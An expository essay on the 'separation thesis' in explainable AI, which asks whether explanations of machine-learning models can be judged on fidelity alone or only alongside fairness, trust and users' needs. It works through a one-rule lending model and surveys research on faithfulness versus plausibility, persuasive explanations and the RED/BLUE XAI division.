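# Can explanations of AI models be studied apart from fairness, ethics, fidelity and trust?

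## What is being separated from what

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why models produce their outputs. It grew quickly in the mid-2010s, as banks, hospitals and courts adopted models whose calculations no person could follow. Researchers promised that explanations would expose discrimination, let people contest decisions, and give doctors and officials grounds for trusting a model.

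According to the separation thesis, which some researchers now hold, an explanation of a model is a description of that model and people should judge it as one. These researchers treat the model's fairness, its trustworthiness and whether anyone should use it as separate questions about the world in which the model operates. Critics reply that an explanation always goes to someone who wants it for a purpose, so the needs of users and of the people a decision affects cannot be set aside.

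### Models and explanations of them

A model here is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). A bank's inputs might be an applicant's income, debts and repayment record, and the output "approve" or "reject". When f is a short rule, a person can read it, so the model is its own explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which gathers the field's scattered definitions into one notation, writes this as E(f) = f. A large neural network is also a definite function, but no one can understand it by reading it.

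The usual remedy is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces something simpler from the finished model. LIME, a well-known example, feeds the model altered copies of a single input, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near that input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes the advantage that a developer can keep an opaque model, with all its accuracy, and interpret it afterwards. The drawback is that the simpler product is not the model itself.

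Two kinds of post-hoc explanation are very common. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output ("with 3,000 dollars less debt, the bank would have approved the loan").

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, defines an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". Both camps could claim this definition. It is about the model and doesn't mention fairness or trust, but it also requires that people be able to understand the explanation, and what counts as understandable depends on the person.

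A model-world explanation describes how a model's inputs, internal parts and outputs are related. Other writers call this kind of explanation "model-level", "model-centered" or "true to the model". A world explanation is about the phenomenon the model predicts, such as why borrowers default.

### A lender with one rule

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a clean repayment record and rejects everyone else. Let x1 be 1 for a clean record and 0 otherwise. The lender never sees where applicants live, but a researcher who does can let x2 be 1 for District A and 0 for anywhere else. The model is then f(x1, x2) = x1, and the applicants fall into four groups.

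| Repayment record | District | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (x1 = 1) | A (x2 = 1) | 40% | Approve |
| Clean (x1 = 1) | Elsewhere (x2 = 0) | 10% | Approve |
| Not clean (x1 = 0) | A (x2 = 1) | 10% | Reject |
| Not clean (x1 = 0) | Elsewhere (x2 = 0) | 40% | Reject |

Half of all applicants live in District A, where 40 out of every 50 have clean records, so the approval rate there is 80%. Elsewhere it is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

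Some questions about a decision can be answered from f alone. For example, the lender rejected this applicant because x1 = 0, and a clean record would have changed the decision. Moving to District A would not have helped, since f returns the same value whatever x2 is. An attribution based only on the rule assigns all the credit to the record and none to the district, although some ways of computing Shapley values, a popular scheme for dividing an output among the inputs, credit the district as well.

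The gap between the 80% and 20% approval rates depends on the population as well as the rule f, so finding it requires the table too. In a population where half the people in each district have clean records, the same rule would give both districts a 50% approval rate.

Someone could know f perfectly, along with every number above, and still be unable to answer three other questions. The first is whether people with clean records in fact repay this lender, which only later repayments can show. The second is why records are so much cleaner in District A. Perhaps people elsewhere lost their jobs when a factory closed, or perhaps earlier lenders refused to serve them, so they never had the chance to build a record. The third is whether a 60-point gap is unjust if the rule that produces it ignores where people live.

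### Two separations

One separation is between explaining a model and explaining the world it makes predictions about. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that XAI by default explains "the model, not the world". Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly described the model, but it would have been dangerously wrong to conclude that asthma protects patients. The asthmatic patients had died less often because they received more aggressive treatment.

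Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations do not close this gap. They describe a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates some phenomenon. Researchers test the explanation by comparing it with the model, and test the model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Neither test examines how the phenomenon works, so even perfect results on both would not show whether the model reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the outcomes in the world.

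The lender example supports them. Suppose every borrower with a clean record repays and everyone else would have defaulted. The rule is then perfectly reliable and the explanation of it perfectly accurate, but the lender still does not know whether a clean record comes from prudence, a steady job or family money.

The other separation is between two ways of judging an explanation. People can ask whether it describes its subject correctly, or they can apply real-world normative criteria, which are standards for what a model or its explanation ought to do for people: fairness, ethical acceptability, trustworthiness and usefulness to those concerned. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) makes a related distinction between an explanation of a decision, which gives the actual reasons for it, and a justification, which gives good reasons. "The lender rejected her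 because her record was not clean" is an explanation. "People who have missed payments are poor risks, and a lender may properly refuse them" is a justification, and it would still be one if the lender had actually decided by tossing a coin. Lipton gives the example of hiring and admissions officers, who attribute their choices to qualities such as leadership or originality. Journalists and social scientists have shown that these reasons often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

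Separating the model from the world is different from separating facts from values. Why records are cleaner in District A is a question about the world, but an economist can answer it without discussing justice. Someone with no theory of why borrowers default can still object to the model's rule because they believe nobody should lose a loan over one old missed payment.

So defenders of the separation thesis cannot show that fairness is irrelevant to XAI merely by arguing that XAI explains only the model. Critics' arguments can have gaps too. Afroogh and colleagues allow that one might view XAI as a "world-independent, model-centered endeavor", and then ask why such a field would be trying to win the trust of medical professionals and investors. This is a fair and somewhat embarrassing question about the field's ambitions, but those ambitions do not change what the explanations are about.

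Trust is hard to place on either side. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, distinguish a trusted system from a trustworthy one and warn that explanations can bring about trust in a system that does not deserve it. Warranted trust, meaning trust that tracks the model's reliability, depends partly on ordinary measurements, such as how often the borrowers a lending model approves repay their loans. But repayment rates cannot determine how reliable the model needs to be, because that depends on what the person trusting it stands to lose.

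### Why fidelity is the odd item

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. It looks out of place in a list with fairness, ethics and trust. Oh and Jin class it as a descriptive verdict, which researchers compute "from the model alone". The lender's case is an especially clear example, because nobody needs a view on the ethics of lending to see that "the record decided it" is faithful and "the district decided it" is not.

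A loan officer who had looked only at the approval rates might well find the district story more convincing. The story would then be plausible, meaning it seems sensible to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes this distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from the language-processing researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, and describes the danger for legal work, where an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary patterns look principled.

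A defender of the separation thesis therefore cannot want to study explanations apart from their fidelity to the model, because without that standard we could judge a model-world explanation by little except whether people like it.

But people also ask for fidelity to the world. Gilpin and colleagues describe a method that highlights the parts of a cancer scan a model relied on, and the highlighted part turns out to be the name of the hospital. The explanation accurately describes a faulty model, but a doctor who had hoped to learn what a tumour looks like would call it useless. Whether an explanation is true to the disease is still a matter of fact, but nobody can determine it from the model alone. Oh and Jin treat it as a claim about the world that needs separate support from established theory or experiments on the phenomenon.

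Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the demand for faithful explanations to particular people with particular purposes. A clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer wants to find the misleading feature behind an error. US law requires a creditor that turns down a consumer to send a notice of its "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the rules and their purposes require those reasons to be the real ones. If no clinician, developer or consumer relied on an unfaithful explanation, it would still be inaccurate, but it would be hard to say whom it wronged.

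Subhash and colleagues add that fidelity itself can raise a question of fairness, when explanations of one model are more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A defender of the separation can accept all of this, since measuring how accurate an explanation is and deciding who is entitled to an accurate one are separate tasks. A harder problem is that fidelity may not be measurable without a purpose in mind, because the field has several measures of it, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

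### How the aims came in one bundle

Much of the bundling goes back to who funded the research and why. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a call for proposals called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Its aim was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from an algorithm and must decide whether to pursue it. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

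David Gunning managed the programme at DARPA. Halfway through it, he and David Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the test had to be how explanations help human users, although it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically. Their framework listed five things to measure: the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, performance on the task, appropriate trust, and the ability to find and correct errors. None of the five directly measures whether the explanation matches the model. The mental-model measure comes closest, since it includes whether users can predict what the system will do.

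European law turned attention to the people affected by algorithmic decisions. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and computer scientists took it to create a "right to explanation". *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) stated that by 2018 the regulation would require explanations from algorithms whose decisions "significantly affect" people. The paper did not set out to settle the legal question of whether the regulation contains such a right, but the belief that it does was enough to make explanation a matter of compliance. Lipton immediately questioned how anyone could prove such an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing".

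Lipton reviewed the literature and found researchers invoking "interpretability" for the sake of trust, discovering causes, models that hold up in new conditions, useful information for decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. He concluded that the word did not name a single concept and that papers were using it in a "quasi-scientific" way. He argued that people ask for interpretations when they care about something that the model's formal objective leaves out. For example, a firm may want a hiring model to promote productivity while being ethical and legal, but it can train the model directly only for productivity. Lipton recommended that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation meets it.

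Doshi-Velez and Kim also found "little consensus" on what interpretability was or how to evaluate it, and they described it as a fallback. When nobody can list every way a credit-scoring system might discriminate, people check its reasoning instead. They added that researchers on fairness and privacy had already formally defined some of their criteria, and that rigorous work on those criteria had flourished without needing interpretability. That observation helps the separation thesis, perhaps more than they intended. They saw explanation as suited to cases where formal definitions were not yet possible, and they thought there were many.

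## The case for studying explanations on their own

Defenders of studying explanations on their own want to define a criterion formally and work on it directly, as others have done with fairness and privacy. Their criterion is how accurately an explanation describes a model.

Few papers state as a general principle that explanations can be studied on their own. More often, they simply limit what they cover. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) say that an explanation must make sense to a human user and accurately reflect the model. They set the first requirement aside because it depends on the "vagaries of human cognition", and study the second. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that they are examining explanations of neural networks themselves,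 and that the field where the network is applied is of secondary interest.

The thesis has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, researchers should study the questions separately, but someone still has to answer all of them before a clinic or a bank relies on an explanation. In the strong version, accuracy is the only standard an explanation ever has to meet. Most of the arguments for separation support only the weak version.

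### Facts about a function

The most basic argument is that a model-world explanation describes relations within a model. The trained model and its specified inputs determine these relations, regardless of anyone's opinion about fairness. The explanation is correct if it describes them accurately, so people who disagree about every ethical question can still agree on whether it is correct.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, put this in mathematical form. They argue that a post-hoc explanation summarizes a model as the mean summarizes a large dataset. They call it a "statistic of a function", a procedure that takes a model f, a distribution D of inputs and one particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers. In their view, LIME's output, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations all fit this definition whether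 or not they are useful to anyone. Anyone who claims that one of them is also faithful or useful has to show it separately.

They put fairness measures on the same list, but this is compatible with separation, because only the judgement that a measured gap is unjust needs a norm. For the lender who approves everyone with a clean repayment record, the gap between districts is the average of f among applicants from District A minus its average elsewhere, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is as much a statistic of f and D as any feature attribution, and two people with opposite views of justice will compute the same number, though they may disagree about whether the gap is unjust.

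Testing an explanation can be just as free of norms. Suppose someone explains an approval by pointing out that the applicant lives in District A. Dasgupta and colleagues would ask how often the model gives the same output to other people for whom the explanation also holds. They call this sufficiency:

m(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also holds for x′ ]

Here x′ is a random applicant from the population that the model serves. The lender approves 40 of every 50 applicants from District A, so the district explanation scores 0.8. "She has a clean record" scores 1, because the lender approves everyone who has one. The scores depend on who applies. If half the people in each district had clean records, the district explanation would score only 0.5. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to measure faithfulness again in every new setting. They give the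 example of an animal recogniser, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

A test on outputs can miss how the model computed them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the step-by-step procedure inside a neural network. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match those in the model. For example, the lender's rule, f = x1, always returns the same output as a model that computes x1·x2 + x1·(1 − x2), because the terms in x2 cancel. But the second model uses the applicant's district to compute that output, so "The model uses only the repayment record" is a faithful explanation of the first model but not the second. Anyone who can inspect the arithmetic can establish this difference, whether or not a regulator cares about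 it.

The argument is sound for correctness, because checking an explanation requires a model, a population and a test, but not a view of justice. However, it doesn't help in choosing among the endlessly many correct statements. For example, "The lender approves half of all applicants" can be correct and still be of no use to someone who has just been turned down.

### Selection for persuasion

Another argument is that scoring explanations by people's reactions could affect which methods a field adopts over time. Researchers publish and copy the methods that score well. Explanations that reassure people or agree with what they already believe can score better, and the scores will not reveal any loss of accuracy. After enough rounds of publication, the most successful methods could be the most convincing ones, even if they don't describe the models accurately. Anyone who accepts these premises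 has a reason to measure accuracy with a test that people's reactions cannot influence.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, made this argument early by contrasting descriptive with persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its form allows, such as the most accurate decision tree of a given size. A persuasive one gives up some fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or mental limits. Simplifying an explanation until a person can understand it already counts as persuasive, so Herman does not mean the term as an accusation. The danger arises when users misunderstand the problem. Past a certain point, an explanation then scores better in tests on those users by matching their mistaken beliefs, even if this makes it more complicated or less faithful to the model.

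Herman's preferred remedy is to work in two steps. A researcher first fits the fullest tree, perhaps 40 levels deep, and then cuts it to 10 levels so that people can follow it. With both trees in hand, the researcher can measure how much accuracy the cut cost. Herman also considers writing the user's expectations into the quantity that the method minimises, by adding a penalty:

C · Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

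Here y_user is the output the user expects for a given input, y_expl is the output the explanation predicts, and C ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how firmly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. When C is 0, the user's expectations have no effect. As C rises, the method does better by agreeing with the user. Herman admits that finding out what each user believes would take a lot of resources, but the formula makes the trade-off explicit.

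The same concern lies behind the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) want researchers to evaluate the two separately and to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

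Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a case that undermines task performance as a test of explanations. Task performance was one of the five things that DARPA's programme set out to measure, and it seems more rigorous than a satisfaction survey. In their example, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. The highlighting looks more sensible when the model is right, so users who go by appearances make better decisions. Their performance improves even though the highlighting has no fidelity, since it never reflects how the model reached its output.

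Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people reward explanations regardless of quality. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited online workers to solve chess puzzles with advice from a program. One group received only the recommended moves. Another also received "placebic" explanations, which add nothing, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third received informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The participants then solved test puzzles without explanations and rated their agreement with nine statements. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, so scoring better than a group that received no explanation is very little evidence that an explanation is good.

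This supports Herman only indirectly. The researchers wrote the messages by hand, and the informative ones taught chess tactics without describing how the program chose its moves. The placebic message was also true, though it was uninformative. So the study is evidence about whether people reward uninformative explanations, while Herman worries that they will reward inaccurate ones. Shymanski and colleagues, who describe their work as still in progress, also draw a different lesson. They want researchers to test whether better explanations improve users' performance, with placebic explanations as the baseline. The argument from persuasion is a good reason to measure accuracy without asking users, but not a reason to stop asking them about other things.

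### Accurate accounts of bad models

Suppose another lender approves everyone in District A and rejects everyone else, whatever their records, so that f(x1, x2) = x2. "The lender rejected you because of where you live" is an excellent explanation of a rejection, though very damaging to the lender. People would have to call it a bad explanation if they required good explanations to show that a model is fair or to make them trust the model.

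People want explanations partly to find faults in models, and an explanation can reveal a fault only by describing a faulty model correctly. The quality of an explanation therefore cannot depend on the quality of the model. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) makes a similar point with everyday examples. Small children trust their parents without asking for explanations, and criminals may explain their conduct plainly, so trustworthiness and explainability can each exist without the other.

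Sileno and colleagues require more of explainability than a defender of separation would. Their notion includes satisfying experts' reasonable requirements and rejecting arguments that experts would find unacceptable. They imagine a device that diagnoses appendicitis partly from the length of the patient's little toe, an inference that any doctor would doubt. A defender of separation would say that the doctor should reject the diagnosis but value the explanation that exposed the inference. Sileno and colleagues come closer to this view in a footnote, where they allow that one might demand trustworthiness when explanations are given, meaning that the stated justification matches the actual decision process. This demand for fidelity applies to a plain-speaking criminal as much as to anyone else.

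Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same idea in their rules for testing explanations. Researchers sometimes score an explanation by comparing it with the reasons a person would give for the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this as a test of faithfulness because it measures what the model ought to have done, and an explanation should work equally well when the model is wrong.

The inference holds, but the claim that an unfair model "needs" an accurate explanation most is a value judgment. People need that explanation because the model may harm someone. The argument separates the quality of an explanation from the quality of the model by appealing to what explanations are for.

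### Narrow problems

The remaining argument is that the field will advance faster if some researchers work on fidelity alone. They can measure the same thing and build on one another's findings more easily when studying fidelity than when studying trust or fairness, which vary with the users and the setting. Herman expects the two-step method to bring quicker innovation and cheaper evaluation, because people working on the descriptive step can do without expensive human trials.

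A narrow question about explanations can yield results that don't need to be worked out again for doctors, loan officers and judges. Dasgupta and colleagues, for example, define consistency alongside sufficiency. Consistency requires that inputs with the same explanation also receive the same output. They prove that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent. Its attributions for an input always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so identical attributions imply identical outputs. LIME does not guarantee consistency.

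Bordt and colleagues agree that mathematical work of this kind can be useful, but they doubt that it counts as explanation by itself. They say that a statistic has an "interpretation" when it clearly answers an ordinary question. A counterfactual explanation does this, because it answers "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Feature attributions are supposed to show which features were important, yet different methods give very different answers, so they cannot all capture the same idea. Bordt and colleagues complain that researchers typically open a paper with the importance of explainability, then move on to derivations and experiments without asking which human question the new method answers, so a field can make cumulative progress on a quantity that nobody knows how to use.

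### RED XAI and BLUE XAI

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, propose separation as a way to organise the field. They think XAI is in crisis because its researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name, and they divide the work into two cultures, RED and BLUE. The names come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. RED also stands for research, explore and debug, while BLUE takes one letter each from "responsible", "legal", "trust" and "ethics".

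| | RED XAI | BLUE XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Learning from data, examining models and fixing their faults | Responsible and ethical use, compliance with the law, users' trust |
| Main audience | Developers and researchers | Customers, patients and other lay users |
| Main period of use | While developers train the model | While the model is in service |
| A good explanation is | Faithful to model and data, actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

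One example is a model that estimates a person's risk of dying from Covid-19, which officials might use to decide who gets a vaccine first. BLUE XAI focuses on the patient or doctor, who needs reasons to trust the estimate. RED XAI focuses on what people can learn from the model about a new disease and how developers can test and repair it.

Biecek and Samek blame five fallacies for the crisis. One is that a user study is the ultimate test of any method. Reviewers ask for user studies even when a method is meant only for developers, which makes advanced techniques harder to publish. Another is that explanations should aim to increase users' trust. A third is that models are either interpretable or black boxes. Even a model with as few as ten parameters can be hard to analyse. Biecek and Samek also reject the hope of finding a single best method, since different methods explain slightly different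 things.

The last fallacy is the belief in a "true explanation" that methods should approximate. Researchers in medical imaging often have an expert outline the tumour and then check whether the explanation highlights the same area. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is poor, but it may also mean that the explanation correctly shows the model relying on the wrong part of the image. Calling this belief a fallacy conflicts less than it seems to with the argument that facts about the model settle whether an explanation is correct, or with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that each network has a unique underlying explanation. Biecek and Samek compare explanation methods to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. The men's partial reports can all be accurate descriptions of the same animal.

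They therefore call for methods that combine several partial explanations, for shared benchmarks and tools, and for researchers with an "explorer mindset" who look for problems nobody thought to test for. They want researchers to compare models that perform equally well but work differently, known as a Rashomon set. They also want to apply explanations to scientific discovery, citing work that used explainable deep learning to find a structural class of antibiotics.

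The antibiotics example shows that RED XAI is wider than the study of model-world explanations, since a claim about which compounds kill bacteria is a claim about the world. Biecek and Samek also bring norms back in when they suggest choosing the model that discriminates least from a Rashomon set. They divide XAI mainly by audience and task. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), a proposal for governing AI, uses the division in this way, with RED XAI for internal audit and BLUE XAI for public accountability.

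### Model-centered interpretability

Afroogh and colleagues question why researchers who study only models would try to appeal to doctors and investors, and propose that they stop. They would keep the analysis of models, under the name "model-centered interpretability", and drop most of what XAI researchers have promised it would do.

Under the proposed programme, developers could still use LIME, SHAP and similar tools to find errors, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour. The programme also covers models that are transparent by design, methods fitted to particular architectures, mechanistic interpretability, and causal studies of a model's internal processes. Afroogh and colleagues insist that the results be faithful, and they admit that current mechanistic methods explain only part of what a model does.

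They no longer claim that these analyses explain events in the world, and they no longer present them to users as credible justifications for decisions. They also distinguish trying to interpret a model from succeeding, so running a tool is not enough to call the model interpretable.

Afroogh and colleagues propose meeting users' needs through other work, chiefly by having experts in the relevant field verify a system's outputs. They compare this with acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed for decades on the basis of clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. They also acknowledge that researchers who concentrate on the model may neglect where its data came from and what happens to people after it is deployed.

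### Who holds the strong thesis

Almost all of these researchers hold the weak thesis. Dasgupta and colleagues call both of their criteria necessary, and Herman's second step is meant to suit the user. Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure that would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, but setting that threshold requires considering how the method will be used. Biecek and Samek go further and propose that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ between a lay user, a radiologist and a developer.

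Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to the strong thesis. They count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions: it concerns the model itself and not the larger software system around it, it refers to things that really exist in the model, it traces causes step by step, and evidence could show it to be false. None of these conditions involves the user. But they distinguish a valid explanation from the best one, which they say depends on what its recipient already understands and wants to do.

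Researchers assume the strong thesis more often than they state it. Bordt and colleagues complain about papers that report a technical result and claim a contribution to explainability without asking what anyone could learn from the result. Those papers treat the thesis as true, but the arguments for separation do not support this approach. The appeals to persuasion, bad models and progress all justify separation by its benefits, so they depend on the premise that explanations should benefit someone.

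### Safety is a value too

Critics can object that RED XAI is no more free of values than BLUE XAI. Biecek and Samek recommend RED XAI as necessary for the safety of AI systems, and their impact statement places the paper in the field of "Trustworthy Machine Learning". Safety and trustworthiness are real-world normative criteria, so it looks arbitrary to call only BLUE XAI "human-values oriented".

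The best reply is that the reason for asking a question is separate from the standard for answering it. An epidemiologist may count deaths in order to save lives, but that motive doesn't affect whether the count is right. Similarly, a developer who wants a safe model has good reason not to let that wish influence the test of an explanation's accuracy, because a reassuring mistake would leave the model dangerous.

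Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that interpretability research can be value-neutral, and compare it with climate science and public health. Someone who must guarantee a critical system's safety needs a very precise explanation, while someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model may manage with a rougher one. Values therefore influence which questions researchers ask, how much precision they require and what evidence they consider sufficient. But once researchers have made those choices, a preference for safety cannot make an inaccurate explanation accurate.

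The objection is valid against the label. The RED audience differs from others because it can check explanations. A developer who learns that a model relies on a hospital's name in the corner of a scan can cover the name and run the model again, whereas a patient has to take the explanation on trust. But Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that experts also trust explanations more than the methods warrant, which limits this advantage.

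## The case that explanations cannot be judged apart from their users

Critics of the separation thesis start from the patients and loan applicants who must take an explanation on trust. They make two arguments that are easily confused.

The pragmatic argument holds that explaining is something one person does for another, and that it succeeds only if the other person comes to understand. A correct answer that nobody can grasp is therefore not yet an explanation. ("Pragmatic" has its philosophical sense here, of depending on use and context.) The value argument holds that whoever produces an explanation must decide what to explain, what to compare it with, how much detail to give and what to leave out, and that these decisions serve some people better than others. Someone can accept one argument without the other, and in at least one kind of case they lead to opposite conclusions.

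### Correct answers and good answers

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) quotes the pragmatist view that explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". Philosophers of science had long treated it as a relation between theory and fact alone. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended the pragmatist view in 1980, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that what counts as an explanation depends on the questioner's context and interests.

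The lender in the earlier example approves everyone with a clean repayment record and rejects everyone else. A woman asks why the lender rejected her. If she wants to know why it rejected her and not her brother, the answer is that his record is clean and hers is not. If she wants to know why it didn't offer her a smaller loan, the answer is that the model can only approve or reject. Both answers are true, but each is useless to someone asking the other question.

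Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, brought this debate to XAI. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question. On a pragmatic theory, it is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. Kim imagines a biomedical researcher who is asked by a kindergartner why his brother has Down's syndrome, and who hands him a recent scientific paper about chromosome 21. The paper is correct, but the boy learns nothing from it. Kim's other example is a picture of humans descending from apes, which may help a child understand evolution even though it is strictly wrong, because humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape.

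Kim concludes that XAI needs a pragmatic theory, because the practical, legal and ethical demands for it come from what users may legitimately expect. This is a good reason to care whether users understand, but it does not settle much about what an explanation is. Both sides agree that the paper is correct and that the boy does not understand it, so they seem to disagree only about whether the word "explanation" applies to it.

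### Understanding without literal truth

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) makes an argument that is harder to dismiss in this way, because it concerns what researchers can produce. Philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be factive, meaning that both the explanation and the thing explained must be true. Without that condition, the old theory that the planets circle the earth would count as a real explanation of their movements. Páez thinks opaque models make the condition impossible to meet. Knowing the general structure of a deep neural network does not explain a particular decision, and nobody can trace the network's successes and failures to particular causal paths through its hidden layers.

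He therefore wants XAI to aim at understanding, which people can reach through representations that are not strictly true. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, which helps passengers understand the network. But the map must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although Newton's theory is strictly false. Páez follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in calling such representations "true enough". Whether one is true enough depends on what people want to use it for.

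In XAI the counterpart of the subway map is a proxy model, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one over some range of inputs. Páez judges a proxy by how well it fits the original, how openly its limits are stated, and how well its intended users can follow it. Those users include doctors and parole officers, who, unlike novices in a science, will never become experts in the thing they need to understand. Format alone can make a difference. In one experiment that Páez cites, 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with one kind of decision table than with trees or written rules. He adds that researchers have neglected how much time people have. None of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people need to understand the proxy.

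Still, Páez is closer to the defenders of separation than his title suggests. He requires proxies to be as faithful to the original as possible, and complains elsewhere that van Fraassen's theory of explanation lacks "any sort of objectivity". He also distrusts methods that show only how outputs vary with inputs, partly because their designers are likely to tailor them to users' preferences. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) takes a similar position, drawing on van Fraassen's philosophy of science. In that philosophy, a theory must agree with the observations and be useful to scientists, but need not be literally true about what nobody can observe. Agreement with observations and usefulness are separate requirements, as a defender of the weak separation thesis would want.

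Páez overstates the impossibility of fully explaining a model's output. The finished network's arithmetic is a complete account of any output, though it is too long for anyone to follow. The randomness he cites, which developers introduce when they select data and train a network, mainly explains why they ended up with one network and not another. His argument still holds in a different form, because anyone who explains a large model to a person must leave most of it out, and requiring the explanation to be true does not determine which parts.

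### When persuasion would count as explanation

If an explanation is good whenever it achieves its purpose with an audience, then a deceptive one can be good. Kim raises this problem for the view he himself defends. If the aim is only to get more oncologists to trust an AI system's diagnoses, hypnotising them could achieve it.

Kim's answer is the "grasp-ability test". An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can understand that one thing happened because of another, and this understanding has three conditions:

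- The audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
- The statements or pictures in the explanation are reasonably accurate, in that they correspond to how the AI system works.
- The audience does not get the answers right by luck, which an examiner can check by varying the questions.

In the lender example, a rejected applicant would pass the test if she predicted that she would still have been rejected had she lived in District A, but approved had her record been clean. An applicant who had believed a convincing story about districts would fail. Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field, as scientists set a conventional threshold for statistical significance.

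The test does exclude the hypnotist, but it relies on a standard that pragmatic theories do not supply. Whoever marks the test must first know the right answers, and those come from the model regardless of the audience. The audience affects which questions are relevant and how well people need to answer them. Kim also does not specify how accurate "reasonably accurate" is.

Recent work shows why the accuracy condition matters. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) designed explanations for a system that detects fake online reviews. Their interviews with ten people found that they judge reviews by such things as first-hand detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. The team then instructed a language model to write explanations around these cues, and 166 participants compared them with a standard method that highlights influential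 words. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

Naveed and colleagues reasonably object that highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a shopper. But a classifier that relies on those patterns may not use the coherence of the story at all. If it doesn't, an explanation that cites coherence describes how shoppers judge reviews and attributes their reasoning to the model. Users might well rate this mistaken explanation highly for trust and persuasiveness, as Herman feared. Naveed and colleagues themselves warn that free-form text can over-persuade.

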